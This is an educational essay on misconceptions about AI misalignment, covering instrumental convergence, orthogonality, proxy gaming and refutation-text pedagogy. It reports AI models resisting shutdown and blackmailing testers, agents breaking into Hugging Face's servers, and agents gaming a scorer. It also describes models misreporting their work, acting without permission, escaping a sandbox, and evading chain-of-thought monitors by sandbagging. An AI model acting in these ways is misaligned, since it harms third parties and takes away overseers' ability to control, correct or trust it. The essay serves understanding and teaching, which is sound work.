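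This is a good reason to be cautious about saying exactly which goal a system has. It doesn't support the claim that a system without desires won't keep finding ways round obstacles. That claim is a prediction about behaviour, and the locked door example is evidence against it.

### Why a system might not stop

A system doesn't need to fear being stopped in order to resist it. Suppose an agent is moving a library's catalogue to a new computer when an operator tells it to stop. The move will succeed with probability 0.9 if the agent keeps running. If it stops, the probability is 0.1, because someone might finish the job by hand. The agent counts a finished catalogue as 1 and anything else as 0, and it picks whichever option has the higher expected value:

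- **Keep running:** 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- **Stop:** 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

Running scores 0.8 higher than stopping, though nothing in the sum represents fear or a wish to survive. The numbers would be different for most tasks other than the catalogue, but running would still usually score higher, because a system that has stopped can't do much. Having money, computing power and access to other systems would usually score higher too, because they help with a great many tasks. This is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence.

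Now suppose that ignoring a stop instruction has a cost in the agent's own sum:

| Cost of ignoring the instruction | Keep running | Stop | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Keeps running |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Keeps running |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Indifferent |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Stops |

If the penalty for resisting is more than 0.8, the agent stops, so even a system that calculates this way does not always resist. But the penalty needed depends on the situation. If it applies only when someone notices the resistance, and someone notices half the time, it has to exceed 1.6. If it always applies but a finished catalogue counts as 10 instead of 1, it has to exceed 8.

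The calculation also assumes that the agent recognises that stopping will affect the task, can do something about it, and chooses by comparing outcomes. A system that has learned to stop when told never makes that comparison. Summerfield and colleagues note that one formal argument for power-seeking averages over all theoretically possible reward functions. Developers don't pick reward functions at random, so that average may have little bearing on the systems they build. People have to test a particular system to find out whether it resists being stopped.

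### Staged tests and their critics

Several tests in 2025 seemed to show models resisting shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues describe one in which researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them midway to shut down. The models sometimes prevented the shutdown, even when explicitly instructed not to. In another, Anthropic placed models in a simulated company, where they read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of trials, according to Space Daily's *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026), and models from other companies behaved similarly.

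Summerfield and colleagues think researchers have read too much into such results. They compare this work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted every sign his own chimpanzee, Nim, made. He found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without realising it.

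They see the same weaknesses in research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. Some of the best-known evidence is anecdotal. People often repeat the story that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit and deceived the worker by posing as a blind person, but they less often mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Studies also often lack control conditions, and many of their scenarios encourage bad behaviour. The blackmail scenario, for example, put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to reach its goal.

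Critics object that shutdown tests may only reveal confusion over conflicting instructions, since researchers often tell a model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down. A model might also waver if it were told to recommend one dessert and that another was better, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity. Researchers could easily run both versions and compare them. Matching results would show only that the model had no special attachment to running, and its failure to shut down reliably would still be a problem for an operator who needed it to stop.

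Anthropic also explains the blackmail without appealing to an instinct for self-preservation. Space Daily reports that the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive. A model given a scenario that resembles the opening of a familiar thriller may continue the story. This weakens the idea that the model was afraid, but a threat that comes from imitation can do as much harm as any other if the model has access to real email.

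Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence about scheming, but they don't claim that it is impossible or even unlikely in future. They accept that agents already form intermediate goals that nobody gave them, such as downloading a software library to solve a coding problem.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with a piece of software to break into and a hidden string of text to retrieve as proof. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models,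 and two of its members carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

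The students who discussed the incident thought the agents' instructions were broader than they were. METR found that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified weakness in one target.

For many agents that was impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Many agents had already obtained the hidden string by cheating, but they believed an automatic scorer would reject it unless they appeared to have used the specified weakness. METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, and 97 showed interest in the scorer, such as how it worked or how to access it. The scorer didn't check which weakness they had used, so the attack did not improve their scores.

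"They were trying to get a pass from the scorer" explains this behaviour much better than "they were following instructions", without referring to feelings. When one approach failed, the agents kept trying others for days. They also sought things useful for many purposes, as instrumental convergence would predict. Of the same 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued whatever access might help the group.

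METR found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

Some agents deliberately risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others. The catalogue sum makes sense of this behavior, which would be strange if the agents had a survival instinct. An agent with an impossible task has almost no chance of success whether it runs or stops. If stopping helps the group and the agent gives that any weight, stopping is the better choice. One agent reasoned that its own utility was perhaps "already near zero" and called the sacrifice rational.

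The evidence has weaknesses. METR had far too much material to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it and didn't check the classification of motives in detail. The model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that some of the analysis was deceptive.

In *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's announcement was mostly public relations. He may be right about the company's motives, but Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted its part in it.

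The criticisms of staged tests apply only partly here, because nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents into attacking Hugging Face, and the evidence comes from hundreds of agents rather than an anecdote. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

But the setting was unusual. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and they were running with reduced safeguards. When OpenAI later tested a model with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

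The agents may also have taken one another's messages as instructions, since OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another wrote "GO", which doesn't look like the behaviour of an agent with a fixed ambition. The incident fits CSIS's distinction between harmful actions taken to achieve some other goal, which researchers have observed, and a lasting aim of undermining human control, which remains unproven.

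### The resentful machine

People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that an AI that resists shutdown must be conscious, frightened or resentful. CSIS warns against reading the staged tests this way, and equally against dismissing them because they were staged.

The two mistakes share the assumption that only something with feelings can pursue a goal. A student who assumes this and is sure that AI has no feelings will conclude that AI can't pursue goals. If a teacher then convinces her that the Hugging Face agents were pursuing a goal, she can keep the assumption and conclude that the agents must have feelings. Both conclusions follow logically from the same assumption.

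This can also happen in the other direction. A teacher who wants to calm a student frightened of conscious machines may tell him that a model is only mathematics. If the student assumes that a system needs desires to pursue goals, he will conclude that the model can't work towards anything, and stop worrying about what it does. How often either happens in a classroom is unknown, but the possibility suggests that teachers should address the assumption directly, perhaps with the satnav, before telling alarming stories. It would also help to avoid saying that a model "fought for its life".

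Two versions of the catalogue question would show which mistake a student is making. In the original, running gives the move a 0.9 chance of success and stopping gives it 0.1. In the second, the agent is taking up memory that the new computer needs, so the numbers are the other way round. There is no cost for ignoring the operator in either version. The student has to say what an agent that values only the move will do when told to stop:

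| What the student believes | Running helps the task | Stopping helps the task |
|---|---|---|
| Without desires, it can't pursue anything | Stops | Stops |
| It wants to stay alive | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| It picks whatever makes the task likelier to succeed | Keeps running | Stops |

Only the last row follows from the description. A teacher who asked only the first version could not tell a student who understands the sum from one who imagines a frightened machine.

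A teacher can explain this without claiming that AI feels nothing, a question researchers are studying separately. Euronews' *Can AI feel pain?* (2026) reports on a study in which models chose to harm users to escape a "pain-like state". A state can affect behaviour the way pain does, but that doesn't settle whether the model feels anything. If a system did mind being stopped, that would be a further loss from stopping, on top of the 0.8 that comes from the task alone.

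## Expecting greater capability to cure misalignment

A student who accepts that a machine can pursue a goal without feeling anything may still expect a very capable machine to pursue the right goal. The politics students, for example, thought such a machine would have too much common sense to turn people into paperclips. Other people get there by other routes, and a teacher who answers an argument the student never had in mind is unlikely to change her view. At least four arguments lead to the same conclusion:

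- A smarter system will understand what we meant.
- It will see what is right and do it.
- Failures are mistakes, and mistakes become rarer with skill.
- A smarter system is easier to instruct.

All four contain some truth, though each depends on a premise that it leaves out.

### Understanding what we meant

Some early stories about dangerous wishes featured a powerful device that understood nothing. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an Outcome Pump, a time machine that keeps resetting history until the future fits its user's description. The user wants to rescue his elderly mother from a burning building. If things go wrong, he can press a Regret Button, and the machine avoids futures in which anyone presses it. So a burning beam falls on him as he reaches for the button, and the machine rates this future highly because nobody pressed it.

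A current language model could easily explain why the user wouldn't want that. But greater capability would cure misalignment only if the system also acted on what it understood. Rob Bensinger made this point in a 2013 LessWrong essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He accepted that a superintelligent AI would work out what its makers had meant, but argued that it would already have a goal by then, and that learning they had wanted something different would give it no reason to switch. Telling it to "do what we mean" would work only if they had made it care about that, and they would have had to do so while it was still too limited to understand the phrase.

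People can also know a goal without sharing it. A good chess player has to know what her opponent is trying to do, and she uses that knowledge to stop him.

Bensinger's argument fits best when programmers write a system's goal by hand. Language models learn a great deal about what people mean before developers start training them to follow instructions, so developers can now reinforce an idea that the model already has. Some critics add that chatbots do what people mean as well as understand it. They are right about most ordinary requests, and it would be wrong to teach that understanding is irrelevant, because a system can't deliberately do what someone means without first working out what that is.

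Even so, recent models don't always act on what they know. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models. It more often complied with system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys a model) that told it to assert things it knew to be false. Teaching it more facts wouldn't have helped, since it already knew the relevant ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face likewise often continued after noting that the attack was outside their task.

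### Seeing what is right and doing it

Some people think a superintelligent AI would discover what is morally right and act accordingly. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that intelligence doesn't guarantee this. His orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that an agent could have "more or less any final goal" however intelligent it is.

*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on a philosophy blog, explains that a final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. Everything else the agent aims at is a means to it. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. An agent whose final goal was to become stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and a very simple agent couldn't represent a very complicated goal.

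The word "could" also limits the thesis to which combinations are possible. The thesis doesn't cover how likely each one is or what AI developers will build, so it doesn't prove that a superintelligent AI will be dangerous either.

A chess program, for example, searches for moves that lead to positions with a high estimated chance of winning. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the estimate, the same search looks just as thoroughly for ways to lose. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, makes the corresponding claim about superintelligent agents as part of an argument for a narrower version of the thesis. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that nobody could build because it would need unlimited computing power. Its definition works equally well for any reward. He also argues that agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically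 possible.

Some moral realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, have a reply. It combines three claims:

1. There are facts about what is right.
2. A sufficiently intelligent system would discover them.
3. Anyone who truly knows that something is right is motivated to do it, strongly enough to outweigh their other goals.

Philosophers have argued about versions of the last claim since Plato. Opponents point to people who seem to know that they are doing wrong and don't care. Defenders can reply that such people know only that others call their actions wrong, and don't really judge them wrong themselves. This reply answers the objection but makes the claim less reassuring about AI. A language model trained on millions of moral arguments might also have learned only what people call wrong, in which case the claim wouldn't apply to it.

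*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* notes that Bostrom's defence relies on the possibility of final goals so stable and overwhelming that they survive such challenges. A realist could object that a system stuck with a terrible goal lacks an important part of intelligence, the ability to recognise which goals are worth having. That objection changes what "intelligence" means but doesn't remove the danger, because a machine with superhuman skill at planning, hacking and persuasion could do a great deal of harm even if we didn't call it intelligent.

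None of this refutes the realists. A student who has considered and accepts all three claims holds a philosophical position, which a teacher shouldn't mark as a misconception. But a student who says only that a clever machine would know better hasn't explained why it would act on that knowledge.

### Treating every failure as a mistake

An AI system's result can be a failure for us without being a mistake by the system's own standard, so greater capability may not prevent it. It seems natural to expect otherwise because skilled people make fewer mistakes than beginners.

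Suppose a bus company wants to make its passengers' lives better. It has an AI planner choose whichever plan gets the highest punctuality score, which serves as the proxy. The planner might consider three plans:

- **Faster repairs** keep more buses on the road. The plan has a proxy score of 8 and a true value to passengers of 8.
- **A slower timetable** makes it easy for buses to be on time, but journeys take longer. It has a proxy score of 9 and a true value of 4.
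- **Skipping stops** lets late buses catch up by driving past people who are waiting. It has a proxy score of 12 and a true value of −5.

Now compare three planners that differ only in how many of these plans they can find:

| Plans the planner can find | Plan it chooses | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Repairs | 8 | 8 |
| Repairs, slower timetable | Slower timetable | 9 | 4 |
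| Repairs, slower timetable, skipping stops | Skipping stops | 12 | −5 |

The most capable planner does the most harm, but it makes no mistake, because its task was to find the highest score and it did. It might predict that passengers will be furious, but their anger doesn't affect the score.

If the company could score plans by their true value, all three planners would choose faster repairs. Extra capability would do no harm, and it would help if there were a better plan to find. Suppose the most capable planner can also think of bus lanes, which have a proxy score of 11 and a true value of 10. If the company scored plans by true value, this planner would choose bus lanes, which neither of the other planners could have found. But if the company scores them by punctuality, it still skips stops, because that plan scores 12.

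The numbers are invented. If skipping stops were worth 9 to passengers, for example, the most capable planner would be the best one even with the punctuality score. The example refutes the claim that more capability must bring better results, but it can't be used to estimate how often more capability brings worse ones.

A proxy can have this effect even if it is wrong about only one thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves this for an agent that moves between three states. The agent usually waits in a common state, which gives no reward. Occasionally it can enter a preparatory state, which gives a reward of −1, and from there it can reach a valuable goal state. It then returns to the common state.

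Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the wait lasts 98 steps on average. A full round takes 100 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or 0.19 per step. Now suppose the proxy's designer knows that preparation is important and scores the preparatory state as +1 instead of −1. A full round then scores 21, or 0.21 per step, but an agent that enters the preparatory state and stays there scores 1 per step, nearly five times as much. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. An agent that never discovered it could stay there would have kept reaching the goal.

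Collecting more preference data won't necessarily fix the proxy. Marklund and colleagues imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A common method of learning rewards from people's choices assumes that those choices reflect only what people enjoy along the way, but people also consider where a choice will lead. The paper proves that, for choices between single steps, this method will learn to treat means as ends even with unlimited data. The theorem about severe misalignment covers only the three-state example. The paper describes more realistic cases where the same could happen, but leaves a general proof for later work.

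Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt had already found a similar pattern in experiments in 2022. They gave agents flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments and varied how capable the agents were, such as by using larger networks or training them for longer. The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In a simulation of cars joining a motorway, the true aim was short journeys and the proxy was a high average speed. Larger networks learned to hold cars back on the slip road to keep traffic on the main road moving fast. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability, so tests of weaker agents would have given little warning. The agents were tiny by current standards, and the researchers had chosen flawed rewards on purpose, so these results don't show how common the problem is.

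Some failures are mistakes in the everyday sense, and repeating a task can help identify them. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether very capable models will fail by systematically pursuing goals nobody intended or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. They divide a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts.

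Take a question with the answer 10. One model always answers 14. Another answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 16:

average squared error = bias² + variance

For the consistent model, squared bias plus variance is 4² + 0. For the inconsistent model, whose answers average exactly 10, it is 0² + 16. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the consistent model scores 0% and the inconsistent model scores 100%.

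In experiments on frontier models, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were sometimes more incoherent and sometimes less, depending on the experiment. This counts against the idea that scale alone will make AI's failures coherent and goal-directed, which some people who worry about misalignment might expect. It also gives little support to the expectation that scale will remove erratic behaviour.

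Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model improves. If total error falls from 100 to 10 while the part from variance falls from 50 to 8, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, even though the model makes far fewer erratic errors. A consistent error doesn't prove that a model has the wrong goal, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time may have misread the units.

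### Being easier to instruct

Newer AI models usually need less explanation than older ones, so a user can describe a task in a sentence or two and leave the details to the model. This makes a system safer only if it stays within its instructions while filling in those details, and if people can tell when it doesn't.

Recent OpenAI models seem to support the argument. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, and as better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra kept more closely to what users had authorised. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

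Less than a month later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article, that the model was better than the company's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It would also go ahead without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even if that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

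Capability rose from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and again to GPT-6.1 Astra, but alignment improved and then deteriorated, at least on OpenAI's own tests. Capability alone can't explain both changes. The deterioration may have occurred because training a model to finish long tasks alone can also teach it not to stop and ask. If a request for permission gets no reply during training, a model that continues anyway will complete more tasks and earn more reward. This is a guess, and OpenAI may have found a different cause.

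Supervision can also get harder as models improve. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write down before answering. GPT-6 Astra had more control over what it wrote there than GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests that included this instruction, and that the model was less likely than its predecessor to break restrictions overall.

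A model can misbehave less often and still cause more undetected harm if monitors catch a smaller share of its misbehaviour. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 2 tasks out of 1,000 and monitors catch 90% of these cases, leaving 0.2 undetected per 1,000 tasks. If a newer model misbehaves in only 1 task out of 1,000 but monitors catch half of these cases, 0.5 go undetected, or two and a half times as many. These figures are illustrative, not OpenAI's, and the real balance might be much better or worse. But a user who finds the newer model more obedient can't conclude that it is safer to leave unsupervised.

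### Failures that capability does fix

Greater capability helps when a system is already aimed at what its users want and fails only because it doesn't know enough. A better model would have told the car-wash customer in CSIS's example to drive. Someone who asks an assistant to cancel "the meeting with Sam" would benefit from a model that can tell from her calendar which Sam she means. Failures like these are common, so people who have seen them disappear with each new model have some evidence for their optimism, but they wrongly assume that the remaining failures are of the same kind.

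Safety tests can reinforce that assumption. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues gave many language models a general capability score, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many safety scores rose closely with capability. The researchers used "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. But on some tests, such as those of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models tended to rate as more dangerous.

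A truthfulness test might ask whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model can improve its score just by learning that it doesn't. That is useful, but it doesn't show how the model will answer when a false answer would get a better rating. A test of honesty has to use questions the model can already answer correctly, then give it an incentive to answer differently. Mythos 5.1 did worse than recent related models under roughly those conditions.

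### Why a newer model may behave better

The best way to separate capability from other influences is to hold it roughly constant and change something else. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) did this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only what their training text included about AI. The models then answered 4,174 questions, each of which described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own.

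One set of questions came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and another from textbooks. The results before any training as an assistant were:

| Training text | Misaligned choices, articles | Misaligned choices, textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| With added documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

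The added documents made up about 1% of the text. They described situations like those in the article questions, so some of the improvement there could have come from training on similar situations. But the researchers wrote no documents for the textbook questions, and the models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs improved just as much on those. This approach lowered average scores on seven capability tests by at most 4 percentage points.

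The advantage remained after all the models had received the same further training as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made the misaligned choice on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AIs. Unexpectedly, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs now did better than the ordinary one, so these effects aren't fully understood. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well through a long task, and 6.9 billion parameters is small for a language model. Still, the experiment produced a fivefold difference in misaligned choices with hardly any difference in capability. Since every version was the same size, it can't show what an increase in capability would have done.

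Comparisons between commercial models are much harder to interpret. Two recent Anthropic models could seem to show that capability cures misalignment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain a model. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

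The newer model was also more capable. METR (2026), which tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, found it substantially more capable than the intermediate Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. (Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models of the same version share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards.) A Mozilla engineer cited by Pogorelec said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding Firefox vulnerabilities.

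Mythos 5.2 is therefore better behaved and more capable than Mythos 5, but its developers could also have changed the examples they trained it on or how they graded its behaviour. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how often models with the other two combinations leave the sandbox:

| | Behaviour training of Mythos 5 | Behaviour training of Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability of Mythos 5** | 39% | Unknown |
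| **Capability of Mythos 5.2** | Unknown | 3.1% |

If training explained the whole difference, a model with the old capability and the new training would score about 3%, and one with the new capability and the old training would score about 39%. If capability explained the whole difference, these two scores would be swapped. Both explanations, and many combinations of them, fit the published figures equally well.

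Anthropic had a reason to work on this behaviour directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its report in August 2026, three months before Mythos 5.2 came out.

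Opus 5.5's results in the sandbox tests also make capability a less convincing explanation. It used outside credentials or files in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, even though it was worse at finding software vulnerabilities. On a test with 1,829 known vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards disabled, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. This is only weak evidence, because the two models may differ in many other ways.

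The fall from 39% to 3.1% may also overstate the improvement. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, and more capable models are better at spotting tests, greater capability could lower the measured rate of misbehaviour without lowering the rate in real use.

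Capability might still have helped. A model that understands a rule better may learn it from fewer examples and apply it in more situations, and Anthropic could have used its more capable models to write better training data. Researchers could test this by giving a weaker model the behaviour training of Mythos 5.2 and running the same sandbox tests on it.

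## Refutation: stating the mistaken idea and explaining why it is wrong

Suppose a teacher wants to correct the belief that a smarter AI would be safe because it would know what we meant. She could name the belief, tell students that it is wrong and explain why. Education researchers call a text that does this a refutation text. An ordinary explanation would describe how training works and leave students to notice the conflict with what they already think. Since the 1980s, researchers have compared the two in dozens of trials, mostly about science.

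A refutation text has three parts, which Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, illustrate with a short passage about a bird:

- **The misconception:** many people think the peregrine falcon is still on the US list of threatened species.
- **The refutation:** it isn't.
- **The explanation:** the last subspecies came off the list in 1999.

An ordinary textbook passage, which researchers call an expository text, would contain only the explanation.

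A conceptual change text has readers make a prediction before they read the refutation. In a text about the maze agent, readers might first predict where it will go now that the doors are blue, then read why "to the door, because the reward was for doors" doesn't follow. Researchers don't always distinguish conceptual change texts from refutation texts, and some of the averages below include both.

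### How the new idea competes with the old one

Refutation sounds risky, because the writer has to repeat the very idea she wants readers to give up. The Knowledge Revision Components framework, or KReC, is an attempt to explain why repeating it might help. *Do Reading Goals Make a Difference for Refutation Text Effectiveness?*, a report on a trial with trainee teachers, lists its five principles. If Ben, who thinks a correct reward determines what the maze agent will pursue, read a refutation of that belief, they would work like this:

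1. **Encoding.** Ben reads that an agent heading for doors and an agent heading for red things earned the same reward, and he stores this in memory. KReC assumes that it doesn't overwrite anything, because long-term memories are permanent.
2. **Passive activation.** Related memories come to mind as he reads, whether or not he looks for them.
3. **Co-activation.** His old belief and the new information are in his mind together, so he can notice that they conflict.
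4. **Integration.** He connects the new information with other things he knows.
5. **Competition.** The next time he thinks about the subject, both ideas may come to mind, and the more strongly activated one wins.

With an ordinary text, the third step may not happen. Ben could read an accurate account of training without thinking of his own belief, whereas a refutation text states that belief.

The explanation strengthens the new idea. Butterfuss and Kendeou (2021), in *KReC-MD*, define knowledge revision as a gradual fall in the activation of a misconception. They draw on a model of reading in which activation spreads between connected ideas, so that well-connected ideas gain activation at the expense of isolated ones. If a teacher tells Ben only that he is wrong, he has one isolated fact to remember. If she also explains why the reward couldn't separate the two agents, he can recall the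 right answer from several related ideas, such as the colour of the doors or the way training changes the parameters.

KReC fits the timed experiments in which old ideas slowed people down long after they had learned the correct ones. It is hard to disprove, though, because when a refutation fails to correct a misconception, a supporter can always reply that the new idea wasn't strong enough to override the old one.

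### What individual trials found

*Do Reading Goals Make a Difference for Refutation Text Effectiveness?* describes a well-controlled trial with 168 trainee teachers who all believed that being "left-brained" or "right-brained" helps explain how people learn. Some read a 177-word passage that began by stating this belief and calling it incorrect. Others read a 182-word passage that was identical except that two neutral sentences replaced the refutation. Those who read the refutation were more likely to give up the belief. It made no difference whether they had to imagine reading for a course or scrolling through social media.

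Mason and Geller (2025), in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, checked whether the benefit lasts. They gave 95 undergraduates texts about six scientific misconceptions, three with a refutation and three without. The share of misconceptions that the students accepted as true changed as follows:

| Text | Before reading | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | 61% | 21% | 29% |
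| Expository | 66% | 40% | 45% |

After two weeks, acceptance of the misconceptions was still 32 percentage points below its starting level for the refutation texts and 21 points below for the expository ones, though some of the misconceptions had come back. The refutation helped, but a clear explanation without one produced a drop about two thirds as large.

Students who found a text surprising were more likely to change their minds, but finding it confusing was unrelated to whether they did. Mason and Geller suggest that surprise makes readers pay more attention to the correct information. Surprise could instead just be a sign that a reader has noticed the contradiction, in which case making a text more surprising wouldn't help.

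Both trials tested students on the same claim that had just been refuted, so a student could pass by remembering that it was wrong without understanding why. WSU News' *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation* reports a similar advantage for refutation among 152 college students who had seen misinformation, but the measure was again how many misconceptions they kept.

Asterhan and Resnick (2019), in *Refutation texts and argumentation for conceptual change*, set a harder test by studying robust misconceptions, which involve several connected ideas, rather than single false beliefs, such as that ostriches bury their heads in the sand. They chose natural selection, which people often misunderstand as purposeful, thinking, for example, that individual ducks developed webbed feet because they needed them to swim. One hundred Israeli undergraduates with no university background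 in science read about the giraffe's neck, with or without refutations of common mistakes, and then explained how traits evolved in other animals.

The refutation group did much better, by 0.92 standard deviations immediately and 0.95 a week later. When asked to write a full explanation of a new case, 36 of 48 students in the refutation group improved substantially, compared with about half of the others. Some of the refutation group also spent up to 20 minutes discussing wrong answers with a partner, but this produced no further measurable gain.

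This is the most encouraging result for alignment teachers, because reading purpose into evolution resembles reading purpose into training. But it comes from one experiment with only about 25 students in the comparison group. Asterhan and Resnick note that trials on robust misconceptions have found a benefit much less often than trials on single beliefs.

A refutation can also be a video. The physics educator Derek Muller made videos in which an actor voices a common misconception and a tutor then corrects it. In experiments published in 2008, students learned more from these than from videos that only gave the correct explanation. Students described the explanation-only videos as clear and easy to follow, so favourable feedback on an explanation is weak evidence that it has corrected a misconception.

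Analogies, like refutations, may improve on a plain explanation. *Roles of Grain Size and Emotions in Conceptual Change*, a 2026 conference abstract, compared an expository text on climate science with versions that added an analogy, a refutation or both. All three expanded versions led to deeper explanations, but readers of all four texts gained similar amounts of knowledge in the short term. Only the version with both additions boosted positive emotions.

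### What the average effect means

Schroeder and Kucera's meta-analysis took a weighted average of 44 comparisons across studies, involving 3,869 people, and found that refutation texts had an average effect of g = 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.51. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text does better than about 66% of the comparison group.

They also broke the results down by the conditions of each study:

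| Condition | Category | Comparisons | Average g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the test | Same day | 17 | 0.39 |
| | 2 days to 1 week | 11 | 0.38 |
| | 8 days to 1 month | 13 | 0.43 |
| | More than 1 month | 2 | 0.56 |
| Type of test | Agreement scale | 5 | 0.23 |
| | Multiple choice | 9 | 0.34 |
| | Open questions | 10 | 0.40 |
| | Mixed | 13 | 0.43 |
| | True or false | 4 | 0.59 |
| Comparison group | Expository text | 30 | 0.36 |
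| | Problem solving | 3 | 0.42 |
| | Unspecified text | 10 | 0.52 |

None of the differences within a condition was statistically significant. The figures for delay come from different studies with different readers and topics, so they are weak evidence that the benefit lasts. Mason and Geller followed the same people over time and saw some misconceptions return. They also cite trials in which belief returned to its starting level.

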